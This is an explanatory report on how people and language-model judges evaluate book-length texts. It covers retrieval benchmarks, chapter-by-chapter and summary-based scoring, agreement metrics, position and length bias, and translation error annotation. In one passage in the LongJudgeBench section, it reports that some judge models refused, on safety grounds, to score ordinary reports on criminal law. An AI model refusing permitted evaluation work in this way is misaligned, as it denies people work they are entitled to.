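# Evaluating texts too long for the evaluator to read reliably

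## Why long texts are hard to evaluate, and the main ways of doing it

Evaluating a long text means judging the quality of a novel, report or book-length translation that is too long to read quickly or with steady attention. Publishers, examiners and translation agencies have done this for generations. It has become a research subject because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and translate at book length, and because researchers increasingly use them for grading too. In this report, the judge is the person or program that grades the text, and a program in that role is called a judge model.

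Suppose a language model has written a 90,000-word novel and somebody wants a score from 1 to 5, with reasons. At an assumed pace of 240 words a minute, a person needs six and a quarter hours to read it once. For a judge model, the novel is about 120,000 tokens long, since a token averages about three quarters of an English word. That is an ordinary length for a novel. Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 newly published novels for *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, and the average was 121,000 tokens.

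A long text, such as a novel, can be hard to evaluate for three reasons. It may be longer than the judge model can take in. The model may overlook things even if the text fits. Or a human evaluator may be able to read the text but run out of time, money or memory.

### Which limit still binds

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, counted in tokens. When Yang and Jin ran their experiments, most models had a limit of 128,000 tokens, and the longest novel in their collection was 397,000. The limit has since mostly stopped mattering for single books. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a window of one million tokens for the model that Anthropic released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, gives OpenAI's model from the same month a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which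 922,000 can be input. Seven novels of 90,000 words would fit in that input together. The window still matters for a long series or an archive, and for older models.

Developers separately test whether a model makes good use of everything in its window. OpenAI's test is called MRCR. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model gets a long artificial conversation in which the same request comes up repeatedly, and it has to retrieve the response to one particular instance. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask eight times for a poem about the same animal, and the model must give back the fifth poem.

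| OpenAI model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

These are OpenAI's own figures. The software vendor CodingFleet reprinted those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, gave those for GPT-5.6 Sol; and the programmer Simon Willison gave those for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. The scores rose over a matter of months. As late as March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that near one million tokens Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, although both carried the same one-million-token label. GPT-5.5 also lost points on shorter inputs, scoring 83.1% between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the range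 that includes the 90,000-word novel.

Anthropic has used a different test, GraphWalks, in which the input is a huge list of links between points and the model has to follow them. Agentpedia took the scores of Claude Mythos 5 from the system card of June 2026, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of a model. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at one million tokens when asked only which points link directly to a given one. When it had to trace the links outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. (The score, F1, combines the share of correct points that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.) So by the summer a single lookup across a million tokens was nearly solved, but a chain of lookups, which is more relevant to judging a plot, was not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, has just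 one test under long context, and it is of little use to an editor because it tests coding. Fable 5.1 scored an impressive 87.6% at rebuilding a program from its compiled form and its documentation.

A more basic problem with all of these tests is that each question tells the model what to look for. The judge of a novel has to notice unprompted that the sister who drowned in chapter 3 may be the one who telephones in chapter 31. A perfect retrieval score rules out only one reason for missing the contradiction, an inability to find the relevant passages when asked. Evidence on judging itself comes mostly from short texts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the texts in seven earlier test collections for judge models and found average lengths between 94 and 446 tokens. The novel is about 270 times as long as the highest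 of those averages.

Human readers' limits have not changed. Reading a hundred novels at six and a quarter hours each takes one person 625 hours, or nearly sixteen working weeks, and a careful study needs several readers per book. Yang and Jin considered it impractical to commission human ratings at this length, so they used existing reader ratings from Goodreads. Money is a smaller problem than memory, at least with a judge model. Anthropic's product page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, so one reading of the novel costs 96 cents. After six hours of reading spread over a week of evenings, most people remember who the murderer was but have forgotten the colour of the car.

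By late 2026, the context window no longer limits the evaluation of a single novel, but models probably still overlook parts of the text in ways that retrieval tests don't detect. Human reading time is as limiting as ever. It also indirectly limits the use of judge models, because someone has to check whether their verdicts are sound.

### The main strategies

The obvious approach is whole-document scoring, in which the judge gets the full text at once and gives one judgment. Because nothing is missing from the input, any errors come from the judge's reading.

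In chapter averaging, known in the literature as aggregation-based evaluation, the judge scores each chapter separately, and the mean of those scores becomes the book's score. In Yang and Jin's version, the judge model received each chapter along with the book's title, genre and premise and a plot summary of the preceding chapters.

Running evaluation, which Yang and Jin call incremental-updated, imitates a reader whose opinion changes while reading. The judge keeps one review and one set of scores, which it revises after each chapter using that chapter, a summary of the story so far, and its previous review and scores. The version after the last chapter is the final result. An early misjudgment can persist through many revisions or get worse with them.

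In summary-based judging, the judge model reads a summary instead of the full book. Yang and Jin had another model go through the book chapter by chapter and compile a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and a few extracts to show the style, which they then gave to the judge. The same summary can be used for any number of judgments, so a judgment can be repeated without processing the book again. This is useful because the commercial models in their experiments gave varying scores to the same book, and Yang and Jin averaged five runs.

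A judge can also read only selected passages. They may be chosen at random, by a search program, or by two debaters who each quote whatever helps their side. The verdict then depends heavily on the selection, because the judge won't see flaws in the rest of the text.

Pairwise comparison ranks texts by asking the evaluator which of two texts, or two matching sections, is better, instead of asking for a score. Yang and Jin note that comparisons often give steadier results than scores but cost more, and at book length the difference in cost is large. A hundred novels make 4,950 pairs. Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so Chen and colleagues ran each of their pairs in both orders. Doing the same for the hundred novels would take 9,900 runs of 240,000 tokens each. At $8 per million tokens, that would cost about $19,000, before any discount for text the model has already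 processed, compared with $96 in total for scoring each novel once.

### What the pieces leave out

A piece is any part of a text that a judge evaluates separately, such as a sentence, section or chapter. Whether cutting a book into pieces makes the evaluation worse depends on what the judge is looking for.

Some properties of a text are local. Someone who opens a book at random can see a clumsy phrase or a grammatical error on the page. Averaging over pieces is sound for these properties, since a book's grammar is the sum of the grammar on its pages. Other properties are global, meaning they depend on how distant parts of the text relate to each other. These include consistency, pacing (how much room each part takes relative to the rest) and payoff (whether the ending makes use of what the opening set up). Repetition across chapters is also global. If a simile appears once in each of forty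 chapters and a different judge reads each chapter, it looks fresh to all of them. Omission is the hardest case, because no piece contains the fault. For reports and surveys, Chen and colleagues distinguish long documents from short ones by their demands for overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics.

A judge who reads the novel in pieces can miss most of the connections between its passages. Suppose the novel is split into 40 chapters of about 3,000 tokens each, and two related passages, such as a promise and the breaking of it, fall at random positions. The chance that they share a chapter is 1/40, or 2.5%. If the novel has 200 such pairs, a judge who takes each chapter alone can expect to see both halves of five of them. When a point depends on three passages, the chance that all three share a chapter is 1/40 × 1/40, or one in 1,600. Larger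 pieces help, but even with four pieces of ten chapters each, two related passages land in different pieces three times out of four.

Passages in real texts do not fall at random. The 1/40 figure is far too low for a question in dialogue and its answer, which sit a line apart, and too high for a clue and its solution, which authors separate on purpose.

One could show the judge every pair of chapters, so that any two related passages appear together at least once. The 780 pairs, at 6,000 tokens each, total 4.68 million tokens and would cost about $37. The same money would buy 39 readings of the entire book, which would also show the judge any three related passages together. Showing pairs therefore only makes sense if the model reads 6,000 tokens far better than 120,000.

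The usual way to preserve connections between distant chapters is to give the evaluator a summary of the earlier chapters along with the current one, as Yang and Jin do in chapter averaging and running evaluation. This works only if the summary includes the earlier detail. For example, a drowned sister's name in chapter 3 may not matter until chapter 31, but whoever summarizes chapter 3 has to decide whether to include it long before that.

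Averaging can also hide a fault that a judge catches when scoring a text piece by piece. If 39 chapters each score 4 and the last scores 2 because it ruins the plot, the book still averages 3.95.

### Checking the judge

Researchers test whether a judge's scores can be trusted by comparing them with a reference judgment, which is a human rating, ranking or annotation of the same texts. Absolute scores are hard to compare because two judges may give different scores to texts they consider equally good, so researchers usually compare how the texts are ranked.

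| Book | Readers' average rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| C | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| D | 3.2 | 3.5 |

Four books make six pairs. The judge agrees with the readers that A beats C and D, and that B beats C and D. It has A and B the wrong way round, and C and D as well. The share of pairs ordered correctly is therefore 4 out of 6, or 67%. The Kendall correlation uses the same count, but subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones before dividing by the total:

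(right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random guessing averages 0. Without ties, the correlation is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1. A correlation of 0.15 therefore means that the judge ordered 57.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

Both measures ignore the distance between ratings. Putting A and B in the wrong order, when readers rated them 0.3 apart, lowers a judge's score exactly as much as putting A and D in the wrong order, when readers rated them 1.2 apart. A judge who took a full point off every book's rating would get the same score.

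Ties complicate these measures, and they are common when judges score in whole or half points. Suppose the judge had given C and D 3.5 each. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only if the reference judgment is also a tie, so the share stays at 67%. They also report tau-b, a variant of the Kendall correlation that adjusts for ties by dividing by the square root of the product of two numbers, the pairs that the readers separated and the pairs that the judge separated. That gives (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5), or 0.55. The tie therefore raises the correlation from 0.33 to 0.55 without changing the share, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated.

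The reference judgment is also fallible, because it comes from people with ordinary memories. Chen and colleagues used experts' scores, rankings or labels, while Yang and Jin used each novel's average Goodreads rating. If those readers all missed the drowned sister's appearance on the telephone, a judge model that notices the error and marks the book down will agree with them less than a model that missed it too.

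## Scoring a complete report or story in one reading

The broadest test of whole-document scoring is LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues built to test judge models. It contains human verdicts and 1,966 texts, which average 9,250 tokens, or about 7,000 English words. That average is about twenty times the highest in earlier test collections, but a 90,000-word novel is about thirteen times as long as these texts.

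### The texts and the task

Chen and colleagues took five datasets from earlier research and built RealDeepResearch themselves.

| Dataset | Texts | Median length in tokens | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports | 9,605 | Three experts scored each from 0 to 100 |
| RealDeepResearch | 640 research reports | 9,610 | Two annotators scored each from 0 to 10 |
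| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer science topics | 35,949 | Two experts ranked the four surveys on each topic |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 263 pairs of creative pieces | 2,179 | At least two of three evaluators preferred the same piece |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers to questions | 1,693 | Annotators marked the final answer right or wrong |
| MA | 90 pairs of medical reviews | 4,516 | Eight graduate students chose the more insightful review |

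The judge models followed three protocols: pairwise comparison, pointwise judging (scoring one text at a time) and listwise judging (ranking several at once). The surveys are the only listwise dataset and come closest to the length of a novel. The four surveys on a topic total 115,000 tokens on average. Half of the creative pieces are under 2,200 tokens, so LongJudgeBench provides little evidence about judging long fiction.

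Each judge worked in up to four settings. The plain prompt gave it only the task and the text. The rubric setting added a list of criteria, and the reference setting added something to compare the text with, such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The last setting added both. (The reference text is separate from the reference judgment, the human verdict that the judge never sees.) Chen and colleagues tested seven models and ran one of them, Qwen3-32B, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of eight judges and 32 combinations of judge and setting.

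To compare the protocols, they turned scores and rankings into pairwise comparisons and counted how often the judge and the humans agreed on which text was better. For VerifyBench, they counted how often the judge correctly marked an answer right or wrong.

### How often the judges agreed with people

Average accuracy over the 32 combinations was 56.4%. The best was 67.4%, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a reference text, and only twelve combinations passed 60%. The averages for the eight judges, worked out from the published scores, differ a lot between datasets:

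| Dataset | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

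Most of the gain from reference texts, which look like the most useful aid, comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer. The judge then only has to check whether two answers match, instead of solving the problem. That kind of check doesn't help someone judge a novel. On the other datasets with reference texts, the average gain is about two points.

Rubrics helped most with research reports, perhaps because experts had scored those reports on several stated criteria that a judge would otherwise have to guess. Rubrics made judges worse at scoring the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews. Judges given both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse on average than judges given the reference alone, perhaps partly because some prompts no longer fitted into the context window. Chen and colleagues counted those cases as wrong answers. They also counted it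 as a wrong answer when a judge refused to score a text for safety reasons, as happened with some reports on criminal law.

The chance level varies between datasets, so 50% is not always the right baseline for these figures. This is partly because ties have to match too. If the experts tied a fifth of the pairs, a judge that guessed and never declared a tie would get 40%, half of the remaining four fifths. A judge also loses pairs when it gives the same score to two texts that the experts did not tie. With the plain prompt on RealDeepResearch, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 35.4%, but its Kendall correlation was +0.29, which means it put more pairs in the right order than in the wrong one. Without ties or failed runs, the same accuracy would mean a correlation of −0.29. On VerifyBench, the chance level depends on how many of the answers are correct. Fifty percent is a fair baseline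 for the creative pieces, because Chen and colleagues left out pairs that the human evaluators had tied.

Experts also disagree with each other. On DeepResearch Bench their agreement was 68.4%, so judges that reached 70.8% with a rubric did about as well as one could hope. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the judges were compared with the average of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked research reports in sets of three, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts agreed on 55% of the pairs, and the judge model agreed with experts on 51.6%. Ties again make a large difference, since giving half credit when only one expert declared a tie raises the agreement between experts from 55% to 82.9%. The judge was better at ranking the six systems that had written the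 reports (Kendall correlation 0.40) than at ranking individual reports (0.25).

LongJudgeBench tested no Claude or Gemini models, and its latest OpenAI judge was GPT-5.2. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than all of the judges tested, so 56.4% may well be too low for current models. But stronger models aren't always better judges. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 46.1%, compared with 54.6% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Hwang and colleagues repeated their analysis with several judges, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Low agreement among experts limits how much higher a better reader could score.

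### Does accuracy fall with length?

Chen and colleagues split each dataset into four equal groups by length and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges across the groups, using the plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but on DeepResearch Bench it was higher in the second group than in the shortest or the longest. Some judges were more accurate on longer creative pieces, and the medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

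Even the three declines may have other causes. In SurGE, one of the four surveys on each topic comes from a basic program and averages 2,156 tokens, while the other three average between 23,000 and 47,000. Chen and colleagues defined a pair's length as the average of its two texts, so most pairs in the shorter groups include the basic survey and most in the longer groups don't. If the basic survey is easy to spot as the worst, accuracy will fall with length even for a judge that reads long texts perfectly. In VerifyBench, longer answers probably come from harder problems, which could also explain a fall in accuracy.

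A better test keeps the kind of error the same and changes the length. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two versions of each answer, one with false statements or harmful phrases inserted and one with true or harmless counterparts in the same places. The judge had to prefer the clean version. OpenAI's GPT-4o was fairly accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse with length, even though the number of insertions grew from one in the shortest answers to eight in the longest. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end.

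The other judge in this experiment was a small Skywork model that outputs a score without giving reasons. Its accuracy varied much less with length, so the decline depends at least partly on the judge. However, the Skywork model was better at catching errors near the end.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have less trouble. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 picked the better of two responses about 81% of the time, whether the input was 4,000 or 64,000 tokens long. Kev-4B, a small model, started at 78% and lost about 20 points by 8,000 tokens. However, the test items come from *LongRM* (2025), where the source material for a question is long, not the responses to be judged. GPT-5.6 evidently copes with a long input when it has a question to guide it, but a judge looking for unknown flaws in a long report has no such guide.

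### Mistaking coverage for quality

In one of the failures that Chen and colleagues describe, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the syntax of the simulation software, alternative programs and other background. It contained only a few sentences on the orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave the report 9.26 out of 10, and the human score was 5.87.

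In another case, the user asked about Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data, and got 14,000 tokens mostly about a different streaming method. Qwen3-Max missed the mix-up and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. Chen and colleagues selected these two examples and don't say how common such cases are. The gaps would also be less serious if Qwen3-Max scored every report about three points higher than people do, because the reports' ranking would be the same.

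Polished prose can similarly hide a broken plot in a story. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of training small models to write stories, includes a story that the automatic judge gave 15 out of 20 for coherence but a human reader criticised for "logical incoherence throughout the story".

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied length on a larger scale. It collected 989 Chinese financial reports by ten AI research agents and scored each for completeness from 0 to 100. The judge model first picked out the passages relevant to each analytical question, then answered yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report compares the company with named competitors. The model had to cite a passage for every yes.

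Longer reports scored higher, by 6.4 points per doubling of length when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the judge and by 4.0 points with GPT-6-luna. This could be entirely fair, since a longer report has room for more of the required analysis. To test whether length alone earned points, Wang and colleagues lengthened 30 reports by 40%, using either irrelevant material or repeated paragraphs. On average, the lengthened reports scored 0 to 1.1 points higher than the unchanged reports did when judged a second time, a difference that could easily be noise.

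The padding test is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 30 reports, it can rule out gains above about 3 points but not smaller ones. If length alone explained the higher scores from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 40% more text would add 3.1 points, about the smallest gain the test could detect. Wang and colleagues also didn't try filler that stays on topic but adds nothing, which made up most of the catalyst report and is much more likely in practice than paragraphs about an unrelated industry.

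Deleting text had a clearer effect. Removing the passages that answered a question lowered that question's score from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna. Requiring the judge to provide a passage for every yes therefore seems a sensible protection against empty coverage, because the judge has to find the answer before giving credit.

Checking whether a report is complete does not establish whether its answer is any good. The two judge models agreed on 85.4% of the completeness checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also looked for ten kinds of flaw in the arguments, such as missing steps and exaggerated causal claims. The median kappa for these was 0.16, so judges that can agree on whether a report contains a comparison may still disagree about whether the comparison makes sense.

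### Comparing whole texts or scoring them one at a time

A judge that compares reports directly doesn't have to decide what a score of 85 means. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave judge models two, three or four research reports on the same question. Ranking the reports together beat scoring each one separately by 24.8 points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. The separate scores clustered at 80 and 85, so reports of clearly different quality often tied or came out in the wrong order.

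Huang and colleagues found the same with responses of about 3,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 identified the best response 74.6% of the time when it saw the candidates together, but 53.1% when it scored them separately. They counted a set of candidates as wrong if a worse response tied with the best one.

These gaps exaggerate the advantage of comparison. Suppose a judge gives equal scores to 40% of pairs and orders 80% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 48% if ties count as wrong, but 68% if each tie gets half credit. A finer scale or averaging several runs could also separate many of the ties.

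The correct answers in both studies came mostly from other judge models, with human checks in Liu and colleagues' study. Those models had detailed rubrics for each question, and many of them scored the reports one at a time. Scoring single reports was therefore good enough to produce the answer key, as long as the judge had a good rubric. Liu and colleagues think scoring can work with detailed, checkable criteria. In 63.5% of the 52 wrong verdicts they examined, the judge had valued qualities that were not in the rubric.

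Comparison is also prone to position bias, the tendency to favour a text because of the order in which the texts are presented. For the creative pieces, Chen and colleagues counted a contradiction whenever the judge picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different text each time. The contradiction rates ranged from 10.6% to 78.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

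The published rates and accuracies also make it possible to work out how often each judge agreed with the human evaluators when it stuck to its choice:

| Judge | Contradictory choices | Pairs with a consistent choice, out of 263 | Consistent choices that matched the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 235 | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 216 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 21.3% | 207 | 68% |
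| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 150 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 142 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 100 | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 56 | 55% |

Consistency and accuracy evidently differ. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict when the order of the texts was reversed, but it was only slightly more accurate than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs, yet its 100 consistent choices were the most accurate of any judge's. It makes sense to treat a contradiction as "no clear preference" and keep the remaining verdicts, which requires showing the judge each pair in both orders.

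Position bias occurs even with short texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, which reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts when the order of the summaries changed. Order also matters when a judge scores one text at a time. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges tend to choose scores in certain positions on a rubric's list of possible scores, and that the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models, but it requires several readings of the text, which is expensive for a long report.

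The reading load is the main argument against comparing long texts in pairs. Scoring two reports of 9,250 tokens each requires reading 18,500 tokens. Comparing them in both orders requires 37,000, and the judge has to keep the two reports apart in a prompt twice as long. With four reports, scoring requires 37,000 tokens, while comparing all six pairs in both orders requires 222,000.

Ranking all four in one prompt brings the total back down to 37,000 tokens, but is harder. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 91.9% of the pairs that Liu and colleagues tested, but got the full ranking right for only 47.1% of the sets of three and 33.3% of the sets of four. Random guessing would give 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%. Changing the order of the reports in the prompt shifted accuracy by up to seven percentage points.

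A cheaper compromise is to compare every report with the same reference report. DeepResearch Bench has a scoring method that does this, called RACE. The judge scores both reports on the same criteria, and the final result is:

score of the report / (score of the report + score of the reference report)

The judge scores each report alongside a reference report, and the result is the report's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If the report gets 8 and the reference gets 6, the result is 8/14, or 0.57. A result of 0.5 means that the two are equally good. Scoring four reports this way takes 74,000 tokens, a third of what it takes to compare every pair in both orders, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of reports. The reference report gives the judge a fixed standard, but a poorly chosen reference will affect every result.

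When only two finalists remain, it is probably worth having the evaluator compare them in both orders, even though this doubles the reading. For a large pile of long reports, it makes more sense to score each one against a detailed rubric, have the evaluator cite the passage that justifies each point, and compare only the reports whose scores are close.

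## Finding translation errors in segments and in whole documents

To isolate the effect of length, Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, gave judge models the same translations in three forms: short segments, whole documents and groups of five documents. The errors are the same in all three, so a careful judge should find about the same number each time. The models found far fewer in the longer inputs.

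### How a list of errors becomes a score

In error-span annotation, the judge marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Adding up the errors gives the score. The most common scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators use it with the full document in view. A major error carried a penalty of 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

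Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, turned guidelines for human annotators into a prompt for GPT-4. Domhan and Zhu's version of the prompt includes an English customer-service message translated into German. The translation drops "the account holder" and leaves the English word "involvement" at the end, which are two major errors. It also has a wrong verb form and addresses the customer with the informal "dir", which are two minor ones. With the weights above, the penalty is:

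(2 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 12

The prompt also has a "critical" category for errors that prevent the reader from understanding the text. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) gives each of these a 25-point penalty, so a single decision about severity can outweigh everything else. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini judged the same mistranslated headline ten times, and the penalty ranged from 6 points (one major error and one minor) to 55 (two critical errors and one major).

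Researchers rank translation systems by their average penalties and count how many pairs of systems are in the same order as in the ranking from human annotations. A judge can miss most of the errors and still rank the systems correctly if it misses about the same share of each system's errors.

### Fewer errors in longer inputs

Domhan and Zhu took their translations and human annotations from the 2024 round of WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition. The texts were translated from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Source and translation together averaged 103 tokens for a segment, 507 for a document and 2,713 for a group of five documents. The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

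The published running times and error-flagging rates for two of the models let us calculate how many errors they flagged per document. With a standard GEMBA-MQM prompt, Qwen2.5-32B flagged about 4.7 errors per document when it judged documents one at a time, but only 1.7 when it judged five together. DeepSeek-V3 went from 5.5 to 2.7.

Most of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, also ranked systems less accurately as the input grew. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 82.0% for single documents to 72.6% for groups of five. Qwen2.5-32B produced almost two thirds fewer flags over the same increase, yet its accuracy stayed at about 72%, which may be because its ranking was already fairly poor and had less room to get worse.

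Domhan and Zhu suggest that the models write too little because they rarely encounter long responses. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated whole English-German documents, its responses averaged about 300 tokens. When it annotated each document's segments separately, the responses added up to about 1,000 tokens per document. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens. A model that stops at its usual length will leave errors out, even if it has read the text well. The same tendency could affect any task that requires a long list, such as finding every contradiction in a novel.

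This explanation is plausible, but the response lengths alone don't prove it, because a model that missed most of the errors would also write a short response.

### Judging one sentence with the whole text in view

Domhan and Zhu's main remedy, Focus Sentence Prompting, keeps the input long and makes each response short. It works as follows:

1. A program splits the translation into sentences or short segments.
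2. The judge model receives the full source text and the full translation, followed by a copy of one sentence from the translation.
3. The model lists the errors in that sentence only, with an explanation, category and severity for each.
4. The program repeats the prompt with the next sentence until it reaches the end, then adds up the penalties.

The judge has to find the matching source passage itself, so nobody needs to pair the sentences beforehand. It can also use the rest of the text. If a pronoun could refer to two people, for example, the previous paragraph may show which one the author meant.

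| Judge and prompt | Errors per document, judged singly | Errors per document, judged in fives | Ranking accuracy, singly | Ranking accuracy, in fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 4.7 | 1.7 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Focus Sentence | 8.9 | 8.6 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, standard | 5.5 | 2.7 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Focus Sentence | 11.0 | 10.6 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

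With Focus Sentence Prompting, the number of errors the models find barely changes between single documents and groups of five. The models still received all five documents, so a long input can't be enough on its own to make them miss errors. But the prompt both shortens the response and tells the model where to look, and the experiment doesn't show which helps more.

The method takes longer. For the groups of five, Qwen2.5-32B needed 58 minutes instead of 13 to judge the whole test set, and DeepSeek-V3 needed 156 instead of 46. Domhan and Zhu point out that the time per flagged error hardly increases, because models spend most of their time writing and can reuse their processing of the repeated text.

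Repeating the whole text with every sentence becomes very expensive for a novel. Suppose a 90,000-word translation has 6,000 sentences, and the source and translation together come to 240,000 tokens. Judging every sentence this way would take 1.44 billion input tokens, or about $11,500 at $8 per million, before any discount for repeated text. Splitting the book into 2,000-word chunks reduces the cost to about $256, but each sentence is then judged without the rest of the book. Novels are also full of short lines such as "Yes" and "He nodded", and quoting one in the prompt doesn't identify which occurrence to judge. Domhan and Zhu consider duplicate sentences rare and suggest adding context or a label where they occur.

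### Other remedies

The standard prompt includes three short worked examples. Domhan and Zhu tried replacing them with five examples about as long as the text to be judged, but the model flagged only slightly more errors, and ranking accuracy still fell sharply for the longest inputs. Asking the model for an overall quality score after it listed the errors didn't solve the problem either.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, worked better. Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4o on 43,307 annotated examples of all three lengths from the previous year's competition. The number of errors it found then varied much less with length, and its ranking accuracy stayed high. English to German was the only language pair in both the training and the test data, so the model evidently learned something about the task that carries over to other languages.

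The fine-tuned GPT-4o flagged fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods did but ranked the systems at least as well, so more flags are not always better. Junczys-Dowmunt found that models often report errors that aren't there, and got better results by judging each segment ten times and giving the most weight to the runs with the lowest penalties. A steady error count across text lengths is a good sign, but it could include a steady number of false alarms. Domhan and Zhu checked this for long inputs and found that the errors flagged with Focus Sentence Prompting overlapped more with those that people had marked.

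All six of these models are old, and newer ones may miss fewer errors in long texts. But with the standard prompt, even a newer model misses many errors in short texts. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 600 English-Russian translations of single segments. With the GEMBA-MQM prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 24.6% of the errors that one expert had marked, while a second expert found 46.8%. A better prompt raised GPT-5.4's share to 51.5%, and combining the answers of three models brought the share to 60.3%, both with about the same share of false alarms as the second expert. Popov and colleagues didn't vary the length of the texts, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would still find those errors in a 20-page document.

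### What the reference annotations leave out

The human annotators marked errors segment by segment, and Domhan and Zhu joined those lists to get the reference for whole documents and for groups of five randomly chosen documents. The correct list of errors is therefore the same however the text is divided, which makes this a clean test of length. But a judge gets no credit for noticing anything that emerges only from reading the longer text. The documents in a group are unrelated, so they have no shared plot, and a name that changes between them isn't an error.

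Annotators could see the whole document, so they could still mark an inconsistent name or an ambiguous pronoun within it. Domhan and Zhu didn't test how well the models find such errors, and argue that judges need to handle length first. That order is reasonable, but it leaves open whether Focus Sentence Prompting helps models find coherence errors at all. It could even make them worse at it, because the prompt directs all their attention to one sentence.

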